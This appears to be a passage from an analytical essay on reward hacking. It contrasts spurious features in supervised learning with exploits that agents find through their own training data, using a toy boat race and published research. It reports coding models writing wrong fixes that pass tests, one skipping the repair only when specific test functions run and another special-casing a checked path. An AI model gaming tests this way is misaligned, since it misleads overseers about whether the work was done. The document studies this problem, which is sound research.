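Supervised learning has a similar problem when the labels record something other than what the designers wanted to know, which is different from the case of the cow on the grass. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a well-known example from American health care, a commercial program that helps health systems choose patients for extra care, such as the attention of dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

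The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs. It took a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, and gave the patient a risk score for the next year. The developers deliberately left out race. They used the patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label, because sicker patients generally need and receive more care.

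Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, the inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrollment in the extra care. At that threshold, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, averaging 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

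The program predicted costs accurately. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the gap was similarly small among the highest scores. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as poverty, discrimination and distrust, which keep people from getting care they need. A program that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are.

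They then trained three new predictors, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding in its own national data, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested replacing the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. With the same inputs and training process, this reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

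This case is much more like the boat than the cow case is. The program did what its developers trained it to do well, as the looping boat does when it collects points. More patients of the same kind and more accurate records would have improved its cost predictions, but not its ability to detect illness that never led to a bill. The fix was to change what it was trained to predict. One difference is that the program could not raise anyone's costs, whereas the boat's own actions produce the run that earns it points.

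Removing inputs can sometimes help even when the target is wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models trained to predict costs, using synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to imitate the original records. One model used all 150 variables, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the care programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

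They proved a general condition for this effect. Suppose that, among people who are alike on the other inputs, a variable goes up with the proxy label but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the variable also enters the prediction linearly, a model trained on the proxy will predict the true outcome better without it. For example, arrests often stand in for crimes. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer offences but is still more likely to be arrested again. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, a model trained on arrests that knows the neighbourhood will wrongly rate that person as more likely to offend than the other.

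Masking can therefore limit the harm from a wrong target, and in principle it could do so for the boat. Hiding which targets are standing might disrupt the timing of the loop so much that racing earns more reward. But choosing which variable to hide requires knowing or assuming a good deal about the true outcome, which, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues stress, is rarely available. Masking also leaves the reward wrong, so an agent that finds another way to time its loops will go back to looping.

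### Is a strategy an input?

A serious objection is that even if the agent's observations contain no spurious feature, the reward function has an input too. It scores the boat's whole run, or trajectory, using one feature of it, the number of hits. A strategy such as looping is also a feature of the trajectory. The number of hits correlates with progress among people who play to win, but not among boats that loop, so it would fit the definition of a spurious feature very well.

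A recent survey uses notation that suits this view. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write *x* for a prompt or the state of an environment and *y* for the model's output. They define the *proxy gap* as

Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r*\*(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*),

where *r*\* is the true objective and *r̃* is the proxy. Both are functions of the same input, so the proxy looks just like a predictor of the true objective, and reward hacking moves the model towards outputs for which the proxy is high and the true objective is low. One of the survey's four classes of reward hacking is "feature-level exploitation", in which a model exaggerates superficial traits, such as length, that go along with a high score.

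The objection is right about the reward function. If we treat the score as a prediction of how well a boat has raced, it relies on a feature that stops being informative when boats loop. The comparison with shortcuts is tempting because this correlation is unreliable. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) likewise describes the health-care program as an example of algorithms that exploit "crude correlations in data". When the reward comes from a learned judge, the reward function is itself a trained predictor, which can pick up shortcuts in the ordinary sense.

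But this moves the problem from the agent to the reward function, and the two have different inputs and make different mistakes.

| | What it receives | What it produces | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow classifier | A photograph | A label | The label is wrong by the standard used in training |
| Boat agent | The state of the race | Actions | Nothing, by the standard used in training |
| Reward function | The whole run | A score | The score is wrong as a measure of racing |

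The run is an input to the reward function, but the agent's actions and the environment's dynamics produce it. Masking the agent's observations doesn't change how the reward function counts hits. Masking the hits from the reward function would stop the exploit, but in the toy race it would also remove all reward, and the designers would have to write a new reward function. Doing so would change the target, as the new label did for the health-care program.

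The two inputs are easy to confuse in a real case involving the video game Pokémon Red. Dharna and colleagues recount how the programmer Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the game. To encourage it to explore, he rewarded it whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from all earlier screens. The agent left the first room but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and moving people kept producing new screens. Dharna and colleagues name the agent's view of raw pixels as one of three causes, and say that the exploit would not occur if the agent observed only that flowers were present, without their exact shape and colour.

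That is true if the reward also depends on the simpler description. In Whidden's design, however, the reward function itself compared the screens. An agent that received no pixels could have stood by the water and collected the same reward, as long as the reward function still received them. Whidden solved the problem by raising the reward function's threshold for how different a screen had to be, and the agent then began to explore the rest of the map.

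The two cases also differ in who is mistaken. A network that labels a green landscape a cow is wrong by its own training standard, since any of the labellers would have labelled the picture differently. Many agents learn to predict how much reward they will collect, and such a prediction could rest on a shortcut, but a boat that predicts 30 points from looping is right. The designers are mistaken in believing that 30 points means a well-driven race. The agent never needed that belief, because nothing in its training referred to finishing the race.

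## Training data that the agent produces itself

An agent trains on its own runs, so every change to its policy changes how often it visits each state, and with it the data for the next round of training. The premise that the data do not depend on the learner is therefore false for agents. Designers choose a proxy reward because it correlates with the intended outcome, but an agent can change that correlation even when the game and the reward function stay the same.

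### A correlation that depends on who is driving

The toy boat race has 8 targets along the course and no bonus for finishing. Suppose that early in training, five policies complete 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the course and score 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. Each additional quarter of the course adds two points, so the correlation between score and progress is exactly 1. A designer who plotted these results would conclude that the score is an excellent measure of progress, and a million more runs of the same five policies would support the same conclusion.

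Now add a sixth policy that loops around the reappearing targets, scoring 30 points and completing none of the course. Average progress over the six boats is 41.7 percent and the average score is 8.3. To find the correlation, multiply each boat's two deviations from these averages, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations:

−583 / √(8,333 × 603) ≈ −0.26.

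One extra boat has turned a perfect positive correlation into a weak negative one. More generally, if a share *p* of all runs loop and the rest divide evenly among the five early policies, the covariance of score and progress is (1 − *p*)(100 − 1300*p*), which becomes negative when *p* passes 1/13, or about 8 percent. Whether score and progress are positively correlated in this race therefore depends on how the boats drive. In the coloured digits, by contrast, nothing the network learned could change how often colour matched the label.

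### How reinforcement spreads the loop

Suppose that 1% of runs loop at first, perhaps by accident, and that the rest are split evenly among the five early policies. A simple form of reinforcement multiplies each strategy's share by its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Repeating this five times gives the following figures.

| Round | Runs that loop (%) | Average score | Average progress (%) | Correlation of score and progress |
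|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.3 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 7 | 7.7 | 70 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 27 | 13.1 | 60 | −0.84 |
| 3 | 63 | 21.5 | 33 | −0.95 |
| 4 | 88 | 27.2 | 11 | −0.98 |
| 5 | 97 | 29.3 | 3 | −0.98 |

The first round improves the driving, because the rule also favours boats that get further along the course over boats that sit still. Average score and average progress both rise after that round, although the correlation between them has already turned negative. In later rounds, the score keeps rising while progress collapses.

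Real training algorithms are more complicated, but Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a rule that covers them too. Let *s* measure how much of some trait an output has, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes the probability of that output. If each output keeps its trait, the average level of the trait changes by

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*).

Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population. In the first round of the race, ω for the loop is 30/4.26, or about 7, so the share of looping runs grows by 0.01 × (7 − 1), or 6 percentage points. Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on a small language model they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The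 equation closely tracked how the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed over training.

An update of this kind can only rescale what the agent already does, so a strategy with a probability of zero never grows, and a rare one grows slowly at first. GRPO, a common method for training language models, compares several answers to the same prompt. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour under GRPO gains weight in proportion to its share of the runs times its average advantage over the other answers. An exploit that appears in one run in a thousand therefore gains weight a hundredth as fast as the same exploit would if it appeared in one run in ten. This fits the observation in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) that some exploits surface only after tens of updates.

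Soubki and colleagues focus mainly on traits that the reward does not target but that spread because they accompany something it does target. These "hitchhikers" are the agent's nearest equivalent to grass in a cow photograph, since they would stop spreading if their link to the reward were broken. The loop spreads because it earns points itself, so it is not a hitchhiker.

### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

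If the correlation between a proxy and the true reward depends on the policy, a definition of a good proxy has to specify the policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a good proxy relative to a reference policy, which they call the base policy. They argue that designers usually imagine some ordinary range of behaviour and write a reward that captures the goal within it. Under their definition, a proxy's correlation *r* with the true reward must be positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

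One example is a traffic simulator in which an agent controls a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward a high average speed. When the self-driving cars behave like human drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But training on speed leads the cars to block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway moving and leaves everyone behind them stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the reference data contained almost nothing about how average speed relates to commute time when cars do this.

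This definition is less strict than the requirement that a proxy never reverse the ranking of any two policies, which almost no proxy meets. It also allows a good deal of exploitation. If round 0 of the boat race is the reference policy, the boats of round 2 are not yet reward hacking, because they complete 60 percent of the course on average, up from 50 percent in round 0. This is so even though more than a quarter of them are looping.

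The main theorem bounds how badly things can go. Let *R̃* be the proxy and *R* the true reward, with standard deviations σ_*R̃* and σ_*R* under the reference policy, and let μ denote a visitation distribution. Then

[*J*(π, *R*) − *J*(π_base, *R*)] / σ_*R* ≥ (1/*r*) · { [*J*(π, *R̃*) − *J*(π_base, *R̃*)] / σ_*R̃* − √[(1 − *r*²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)] }.

The left side is the gain in true reward, and the right side is the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference data. The χ² divergence measures that movement. It is the average of μ_π/μ_base over the new policy's visits, minus 1, so it is zero when the two distributions are the same and very large when the new policy spends its time where the reference policy rarely went.

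We can apply the theorem to the toy race by treating each whole run as a single action. After round 1, it guarantees that average progress has risen by at least 11 percentage points, and the actual rise is 20. After round 2, the guaranteed rise is 10 points and the actual rise is 11. After round 3, the theorem rules out only a fall of more than 18 points, and the actual fall is 17. The theorem also requires that the new policy take only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. If the reference data came from the five early boats alone, *r* would be 1 and the penalty would vanish, but the theorem would not cover looping.

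Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward when the agent diverges from a reference policy. Developers who train language models on human preferences already use a similar penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions, not the states that the actions lead to. The difference matters in long tasks. In a simulator of diabetes care whose proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The true reward, in thousands, was −73 for the reference policy and −599 for an agent trained on the proxy without a penalty. Penalising changes in actions gave between −73 and −75, while penalising changes in both visited states and actions gave −48, close to the −43 of an agent trained on the true reward. The results with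 a penalty are for the best strength tried, which designers could identify only if they had some way to measure the true reward.

### The same tests with a better searcher

An exploit enters an agent's data only if the agent can find it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how much this depends on which model is searching. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. In each task, a model submits a fix and a test suite serves as the verifier. Rajan showed language models the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and asked them to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests. Rajan then ran every passing submission and the correct fix on further inputs, and counted a task as hackable if any of those submissions behaved differently from the correct fix.

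With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4 percent of the tasks were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same prompt, the average over three runs was 57.8 percent. One of Sonnet 4's submissions skipped the repair only when it detected that one of two specific test functions was running.

A submission that differs from the correct fix may still be a valid alternative, so Rajan also gives a stricter count, which includes only differences on inputs that the bug report itself describes:

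| Attacker | Any difference (%) | Difference on an input in the bug report (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without sight of the correct fix | 32.0 | 10.2 |

The stronger attacker found two to three times as many hackable tasks on either count. When the stronger attacker did not have the correct fix, which an agent in training would not see, it found far fewer. There is no matching figure for Sonnet 4. The tasks come from only two projects, and language models wrote the inputs for the check. But both attackers faced the same tests, and Rajan concludes that a hackability rate "describes the tests and the attacker together".

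These attackers were told to cheat. Models that are trying to solve a task submit far fewer wrong fixes that pass. On DeepSWE, another set of coding tasks, Sonnet 5.5 found an accepted wrong fix for 9 of 112 tasks when asked to attack them. Rajan's review confirmed 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing submissions from five leading models that were trying to solve the tasks. Although the figures use different units (tasks and submissions), they suggest that a test suite can contain many loopholes that rarely appear in a given model's data. Reinforcement can then make a rare exploit common, as in the boat race.

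Developers meet the same problem in practice. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited the environments before training but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some fixes removed leaked answers, and others repaired broken tasks. The report describes training, in which increasingly capable agents try to maximise reward, as the real test of the environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) likewise reports that its work on reward hacking uncovered many exploit paths that the developers had not seen during training.

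Early evidence for this came from much smaller systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents with networks of different sizes on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one highway simulation, small networks learned to merge into traffic, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the other cars could keep moving fast. The thresholds at which these sudden drops occurred are now of historical interest, since the networks were small and learned a single task from scratch.

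Their correlation measurements are still useful because they show that the example of the six boats is too simple. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy from the first 1 percent of training, and again for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policy but usually still strongly positive, even where reward hacking had occurred. This is probably because a correlation within one policy compares that policy's runs only with one another. If a boat always loops but drifts slightly further along the course in its higher-scoring runs, its score and progress are positively correlated, even though it does far worse than a boat that races. A designer who checks the correlation on the trained agent's runs can therefore miss an exploit that a comparison with the reference policy would reveal.

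### Predictors that change what they predict

Supervised systems also change their own data once people act on their output, which is the best objection to distinguishing the two kinds of learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change traffic, and recommendations change what people buy.

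Their theory replaces the fixed dataset with a *distribution map* *D*(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E_{*Z* ∼ *D*(θ)} [ℓ(*Z*; θ)],

where ℓ is the loss on a data point *Z*. A model is performatively *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively *stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it produces. A bank with a stable model could retrain on its newest data and get the same model back.

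A biased coin shows how the two differ. Before each toss, the model receives a signal *X*, which is 1 or −1, and predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*X*. The signal and the prediction both influence the coin, so the true probability of heads is ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ)*X*. The stable model has θ = 0.25. When *X* is 1, it predicts heads with 75 percent probability, and the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. The optimal model has θ = ⅓. When *X* is 1, it predicts 83 percent, but the coin lands heads only 77 percent of the time. The optimal model still has the lower average squared loss, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

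Here, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, converging to the stable model at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in general if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. If the response is too strong, retraining can oscillate forever.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extended the good news to strong responses. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and then promotes the videos with high predictions. Average watch time is α*f*\* + β*h*, where *f*\* is a *stable signal* that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, *h* is the current prediction, and β is the strength of the feedback. Each round of retraining minimises the squared error plus a penalty δ on large predictions, which gives

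*f*_{t+1} = [α/(1 + δ)] *f*\* + [β/(1 + δ)] *f*_t.

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so with positive feedback, retraining converges if δ is greater than β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 3, retraining without a penalty triples the distance from the fixed point each round. With δ = 6, it converges to *f*\*/4, which is too small everywhere but ranks the videos correctly by quality. The learner can recover the stable signal even when its own influence on watch time is much larger.

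This result is strong evidence against the claim that self-produced data must ruin a learner. But it depends on the recorded outcome containing the signal that designers care about, as watch time contains some trace of quality. A boat's score records only points, so retraining on it could at most recover an accurate estimate of how many points each way of driving earns, and looping earns the most.

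In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model the data at time *t* as a mixture, (1 − α_t)*D*(θ) + α_t*P*_t, where *D*(θ) depends on the learner's parameters θ, *P*_t drifts independently of the learner, and α_t is the weight on *P*_t. When a cow classifier receives its first beach photo, the change comes from *P*_t. The boats in the table caused all of the change in their data themselves.

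### Waiting for the brake light

Some agents do rely on spurious features in the ordinary sense, and the data they produce themselves expose this. In imitation learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of what an expert saw and did, with the expert's actions as labels. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures of the dashboard and the view through the windshield. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it can't indicate when to start braking. A network trained without the dashboard in view learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

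De Haan and colleagues cite measurements that show the same pattern. In a simulated city, a driving network that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered an average of 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other network, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. They found similar effects in simple control tasks and Atari games after adding the previous action to the input. Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then test different subsets, by consulting the expert or running the resulting policies, to find which inputs the decision really depends on.

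The problem persists in larger models. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, trained a small module to correct a robot's main model by imitating a human operator who takes over when the robot errs. In the obvious design, the module receives the main model's planned action as input. Guo and colleagues proved that learning the correction is then equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, so the module cancels the main model's action instead of correcting it, and no amount of data helps. They therefore withhold that input. They also note that some researchers attribute such failures to the shift in data that feedback causes and reject the label of causal confusion.

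Masking works in these cases because the expert's action was the right label and the problem was in an input. The agent's actions change what it sees, as the boat's do, but imitation training does not reward it for those changes.

### Credit for moving the data

Perdomo and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning can be thought of as a case of performative prediction, with the policy as the model and the visited states and actions as the data. They are right about the form, but the two differ in what the training procedure gives the learner credit for.

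Changing a predictor's parameters can lower its performative risk by making the predictions fit the existing data better or by making the data easier to predict. Ordinary retraining optimizes only the fit to existing data, so it does not favor parameters for making the data easier to predict. This is why the retrained coin model stops at honest predictions of 75 percent, although exaggerated predictions would lower its loss.

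An agent's expected return depends only on rewards and visit counts. The policy doesn't affect the reward for a given action in a given state, so it can improve the return only by changing the distribution of states and actions the agent visits. This is true whether the boat is learning to steer around the course or to circle in one place. In terms of performative prediction, reinforcement learning optimizes for the optimal point, and the exaggerating coin model is a small example of what this can produce.

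The dividing line is thus not quite the one between supervised and reinforcement learning, because a predictor can also get credit for its influence on the data. This happens in the methods Lee and Zrnic study, which slightly perturb a deployed predictor to learn how the data change in response, and then use that knowledge to lower the performative risk. It would also happen with a series of ordinary predictors if a video platform kept whichever version produced the most watch time.

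Exploits can also receive credit through the selection of training examples. SWE-smith, a project that generates coding tasks, released 5,016 records of agents at work, which its developers had used to train another coding model by imitation. They kept a record only if the agent's submission passed the tests. Rajan examined 873 records, one per task, in which the submission differed from the correct fix. A language model reviewed these submissions and judged 60 of them (6.9 percent) wrong. One contained a special case for the exact path that the test checked. The imitating model trained on a fixed dataset without a reward, but the selection had already rewarded other agents' exploits and made them labels for that model to learn from.

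## When the exploited bug is the stable cause of reward

The assumption that the intended relation holds in every setting while the shortcut fails in some is true of the cow classifier but can be false of an exploit. If a bug gives reward on every track, it is a stable cause of reward, and a method that looks for stable causes will keep the exploit.

### Grass does not make a cow

Researchers call it an *intervention* when someone sets a variable *X* to a chosen value *x*, and they write this as do(*X* = *x*). In the photographs of cows, the grass is correlated with the label, but intervening on the grass would not change the correct label. In the boat race, intervening on the hits does change the score. Hitting a target adds a point in the lagoon as well as on the course, and it would still add one if someone took the controls and steered the boat into a target at random.

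A spectator at human races could not easily tell whether hitting targets or making progress earns points, because skilled players do both well. The player's skill is a *confounder*, a hidden variable that influences both the action and the reward. An agent steering the boat itself can separate the two explanations by turning around and hitting the same targets again. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that learning from one's own actions has this advantage in general. When an agent learns from its own exploration, no such hidden variable influences its exploratory actions, so the rewards that follow an action show what the action causes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes each episode of online learning as an intervention, in which the agent sets its actions according to a policy and observes the result.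 OpenAI's agent therefore had better evidence about where points come from than anyone who had only watched people play.

Agents can still rely on correlations that are not causal. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes a T-shaped maze with a reward pill in the left or right arm and a floor of either grass or sand. One agent trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Its choice of arm came to depend strongly on the floor and only weakly on the pill. A second agent trained on all four combinations and went to the pill regardless of the floor. The floor is a spurious feature because changing it does not move the pill.

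An agent's own habits can also create such correlations. *Bad Habits* (2023) shows, in theory and in experiments, that an agent that keeps following the same trajectories can learn correlations that hold only along them, and can fail when something pushes it off its usual path. For example, a boat that always enters the lagoon at the same moment might learn to turn by the clock instead of by its position. So acting doesn't guarantee that an agent gets every cause right. But the boat's mistake is about when to turn. Hits still bring points, and correcting the mistake would make the boat loop more reliably.

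### What an invariant representation keeps

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) works out what invariance means for agents in a family of settings that differ only in what the agent observes. All the settings share the same hidden, or *latent*, states *s*, actions, dynamics *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) and reward function. Each setting *e* has its own function *q*ₑ, which turns the latent state into an observation *x*. For a robot that washes dishes, the settings might be kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper. The word "block" refers to a further assumption that the possible observations divide into separate blocks, one for each latent state, so that each observation identifies the latent state.

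The representation should discard irrelevant details, such as the wallpaper, and keep whatever the agent needs to predict its rewards. Two observations may share a representation only if, for every action, they have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next representation. Zhang and colleagues call such a representation a *model-irrelevance abstraction*. Because both conditions hold at every step, a policy that acts on the representation earns the same return in the simplified model as in the full one.

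Under the paper's first theorem, when the observation is a list of separate variables, keeping exactly the reward's *causal ancestors* gives a model-irrelevance abstraction for every setting in the family. The causal ancestors are the variables on which the reward directly depends, every variable that influences one of these at the next time step, every variable that influences those, and so on until there are none left to add.

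The direct causes of the reward are not enough, because an agent has to predict its whole return. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle suffice to predict the reward. But the next position and angle also depend on their velocities, so the representation should include those too. When all relations are linear, Zhang and colleagues find the reward's ancestors by repeating the method of Peters and colleagues, first with the reward as the target and then with each cause they find.

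A second version of the method, which trains a neural network, can remove spurious features from an agent's input. In one experiment, an agent had to swing up a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues gave it an extra input equal to one of the true readings multiplied by one in the first training setting, two in the second, and three at test. They also added noise to the true reading, which made the extra input more attractive during training. Their method left a much smaller gap between training and test performance than either pooled training or invariant risk minimization.

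Zhang and colleagues do not discuss exploits, but their theorem applies to the toy boat race. Suppose the observation lists the boat's position and heading, which targets are standing, how long until each missing target reappears, the colour of the water, and the boat's place among its rivals. A point depends directly on where the boat is and whether a target is standing there, and whether a target is standing depends on its countdown at the previous step. The countdowns are therefore ancestors of the reward, so the theorem keeps them, although they make the loop possible. It correctly drops the colour of the water. It also drops the boat's place among its rivals, provided this has no effect on later points, even though this is the listed variable closest to what the designers want.

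The same reasoning applies to any bug that affects the reward, directly or through later states. If the bug appears in the observation as a variable, that variable is an ancestor of the reward. If it is part of how the game works, it belongs to the dynamics that all the settings share. In the simplified model, the loop still earns 30 points and the course earns 8, so an agent that maximises its return will loop.

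### Invariant actions

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, apply invariance to the choice of actions, without building a model of the environment. They take the formula for invariant risk minimization and put a policy where the classifier was:

maximise Σ_d *R*ᵈ(π ∘ Φ) over Φ and π,

on condition that, in every training setting *d*, no other policy on top of Φ earns more than π.

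Here *R*ᵈ is the expected total reward in setting *d*, and Φ turns observations into features as before. In practice, each setting has its own policy, and the agent acts on their average. Training updates the policies in turn, adjusting each one so that the average earns more reward in that policy's setting. Sonar and colleagues describe the aim as finding the "causes of successful actions", and count an action as successful if it earns high reward.

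The invariant method works well against distractions. In one task, a robot must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Sonar and colleagues trained it with red and green keys, then tested it with grey ones. Ordinary training and the invariant method both earned an average reward of 0.94 with the familiar colours. With grey keys, ordinary training fell to 0.80 and the invariant method to 0.85, and the invariant method's results varied much less between training runs. In a control problem with 1,000 distracting readings and ten training settings, the invariant method had a test cost of 43 (lower is better), compared with 69 for ordinary training and 32 for a controller that saw only the true state.

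A third experiment gives more support to the hope that invariance will remove exploits. A robot with a hook for a hand learned to open doors whose hinges had little or no friction. In three of five runs, ordinary training produced a robot that used the outside of the hook, which works on an easy door but is less dependable on a stiff one. The invariant method produced a robot that hooked the handle in all five runs. On the stiffest test doors it succeeded 81 percent of the time, against 78 percent for ordinary training, though results varied by more than 12 points between runs. The training settings differed only slightly in friction, but the invariant method still produced the sturdier strategy, which is also the one people would expect. If exploits are fragile and intended strategies are sturdy, the method should also favor intended strategies over exploits.

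However, both ways of using the hook open the door, so the robot was choosing between two strategies that achieve the intended outcome. In a boat race, the more reliable way to earn points may be to circle in a loop instead of finishing the race.

### Three tracks

Suppose the toy game has three tracks, with 8, 14 and 5 targets on their courses. Each track also has a lagoon where a boat can earn 30 points by looping until time runs out. The score is still the number of hits. Progress is the share of the course a boat has covered, so it equals 1 when the boat finishes. We can treat the tracks as three settings and ask whether hits or progress has an invariant relation to the score.

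The table below shows the relations for boats that follow the course, some of which stop early. The last two rows use a different target, a race marshal's record of how much of the course each boat covers.

| | Track A | Track B | Track C | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets on the course | 8 | 14 | 5 | |
| Score per hit | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Score per completed course | 8 | 14 | 5 | No |
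| Marshal's record per hit | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.2 | No |
| Marshal's record per completed course | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

When the target is the score, a rule of one point per hit fits every track exactly. No single rule based on progress fits all three tracks, and the best compromise, 9 points for a completed course, is off by 1, 5 and 4 points. If a rule uses both variables, the only weights that fit all three tracks are 1 for hits and 0 for progress, so an invariance method keeps hits and rejects progress.

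Adding boats that loop makes progress look worse. Suppose that on each track a third of the boats stay at the start, a third finish and a third loop. The boats that make no progress, which are those that stay at the start and those that loop, now average 15 points, while those that finish have 8, 14 or 5, depending on the track. Finishing therefore goes with 7, 1 or 10 fewer points, while the score per hit is still 1.

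The loop also satisfies the condition that Sonar and colleagues place on policies, because it earns the most on all three tracks. Racing properly fails the condition on every track, as long as the representation leaves the agent enough information to drive either way. The loop earns 30 points wherever it is, while the reward for racing varies with the track.

The result reverses if the marshal's record is the target. A hit is worth an eighth, a fourteenth or a fifth of a course to a boat that follows the course, depending on the track, and nothing to a boat that loops. A completed course counts as 1 on every track. The same method, applied to the same boats and tracks, therefore now keeps progress and rejects hits.

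Invariance finds stable causes of whatever quantity serves as the target, so it can favour the intended outcome only if someone has already measured that outcome, at least roughly. In the coloured digits, invariance led to shape because the labels were a noisy record of the digits' true classes. Designers who had the marshal's record for every run could use it as the reward without needing an invariance method. If they had it for only some runs, invariance might help them learn a predictor of progress that works on all three tracks. The agent would then train on scores from this predictor, which would be a learned judge.

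### The argument and three objections

The case against the premise about stability can now be set out step by step:

1. Invariance methods keep the variables whose relation to the target is the same in every setting.
2. When these methods train an agent, the target comes from the proxy reward.
3. If every setting contains the same bug, the actions that exploit it produce reward in the same way in every setting.
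4. The intended outcome goes along with the proxy reward only under some policies, and often to a different degree in different settings.

If all this is true, an invariance method keeps the information the exploit depends on and may discard information about the intended outcome. The papers by Zhang et al. and Sonar et al. support the description of the methods, but neither draws this conclusion about exploits.

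Many bugs are not stable, and the argument does not cover them. For example, a strategy that depends on a quirk of one physics simulator will fail in another, and training in both may well remove it. But a bug can survive without being present everywhere. Suppose that only track A has a lagoon. An agent that can tell the tracks apart will loop on A and race on the other two, earning 49 points in total, compared with 27 for racing on all three. Looping is now possible on only one track, but the rule that a hit earns a point is as stable as before.

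A bug also doesn't have to work every time to be worth exploiting. Suppose the lagoon's targets reappear with probability *q*, and otherwise a looping boat hits each of the three once and gets nothing more. Looping then earns 3 + 27*q* points on average, which is more than racing earns if *q* is above 19 percent on track A, 41 percent on track B and 7 percent on track C. A boat that notices the failure and goes back to the course could gain from an even less reliable bug.

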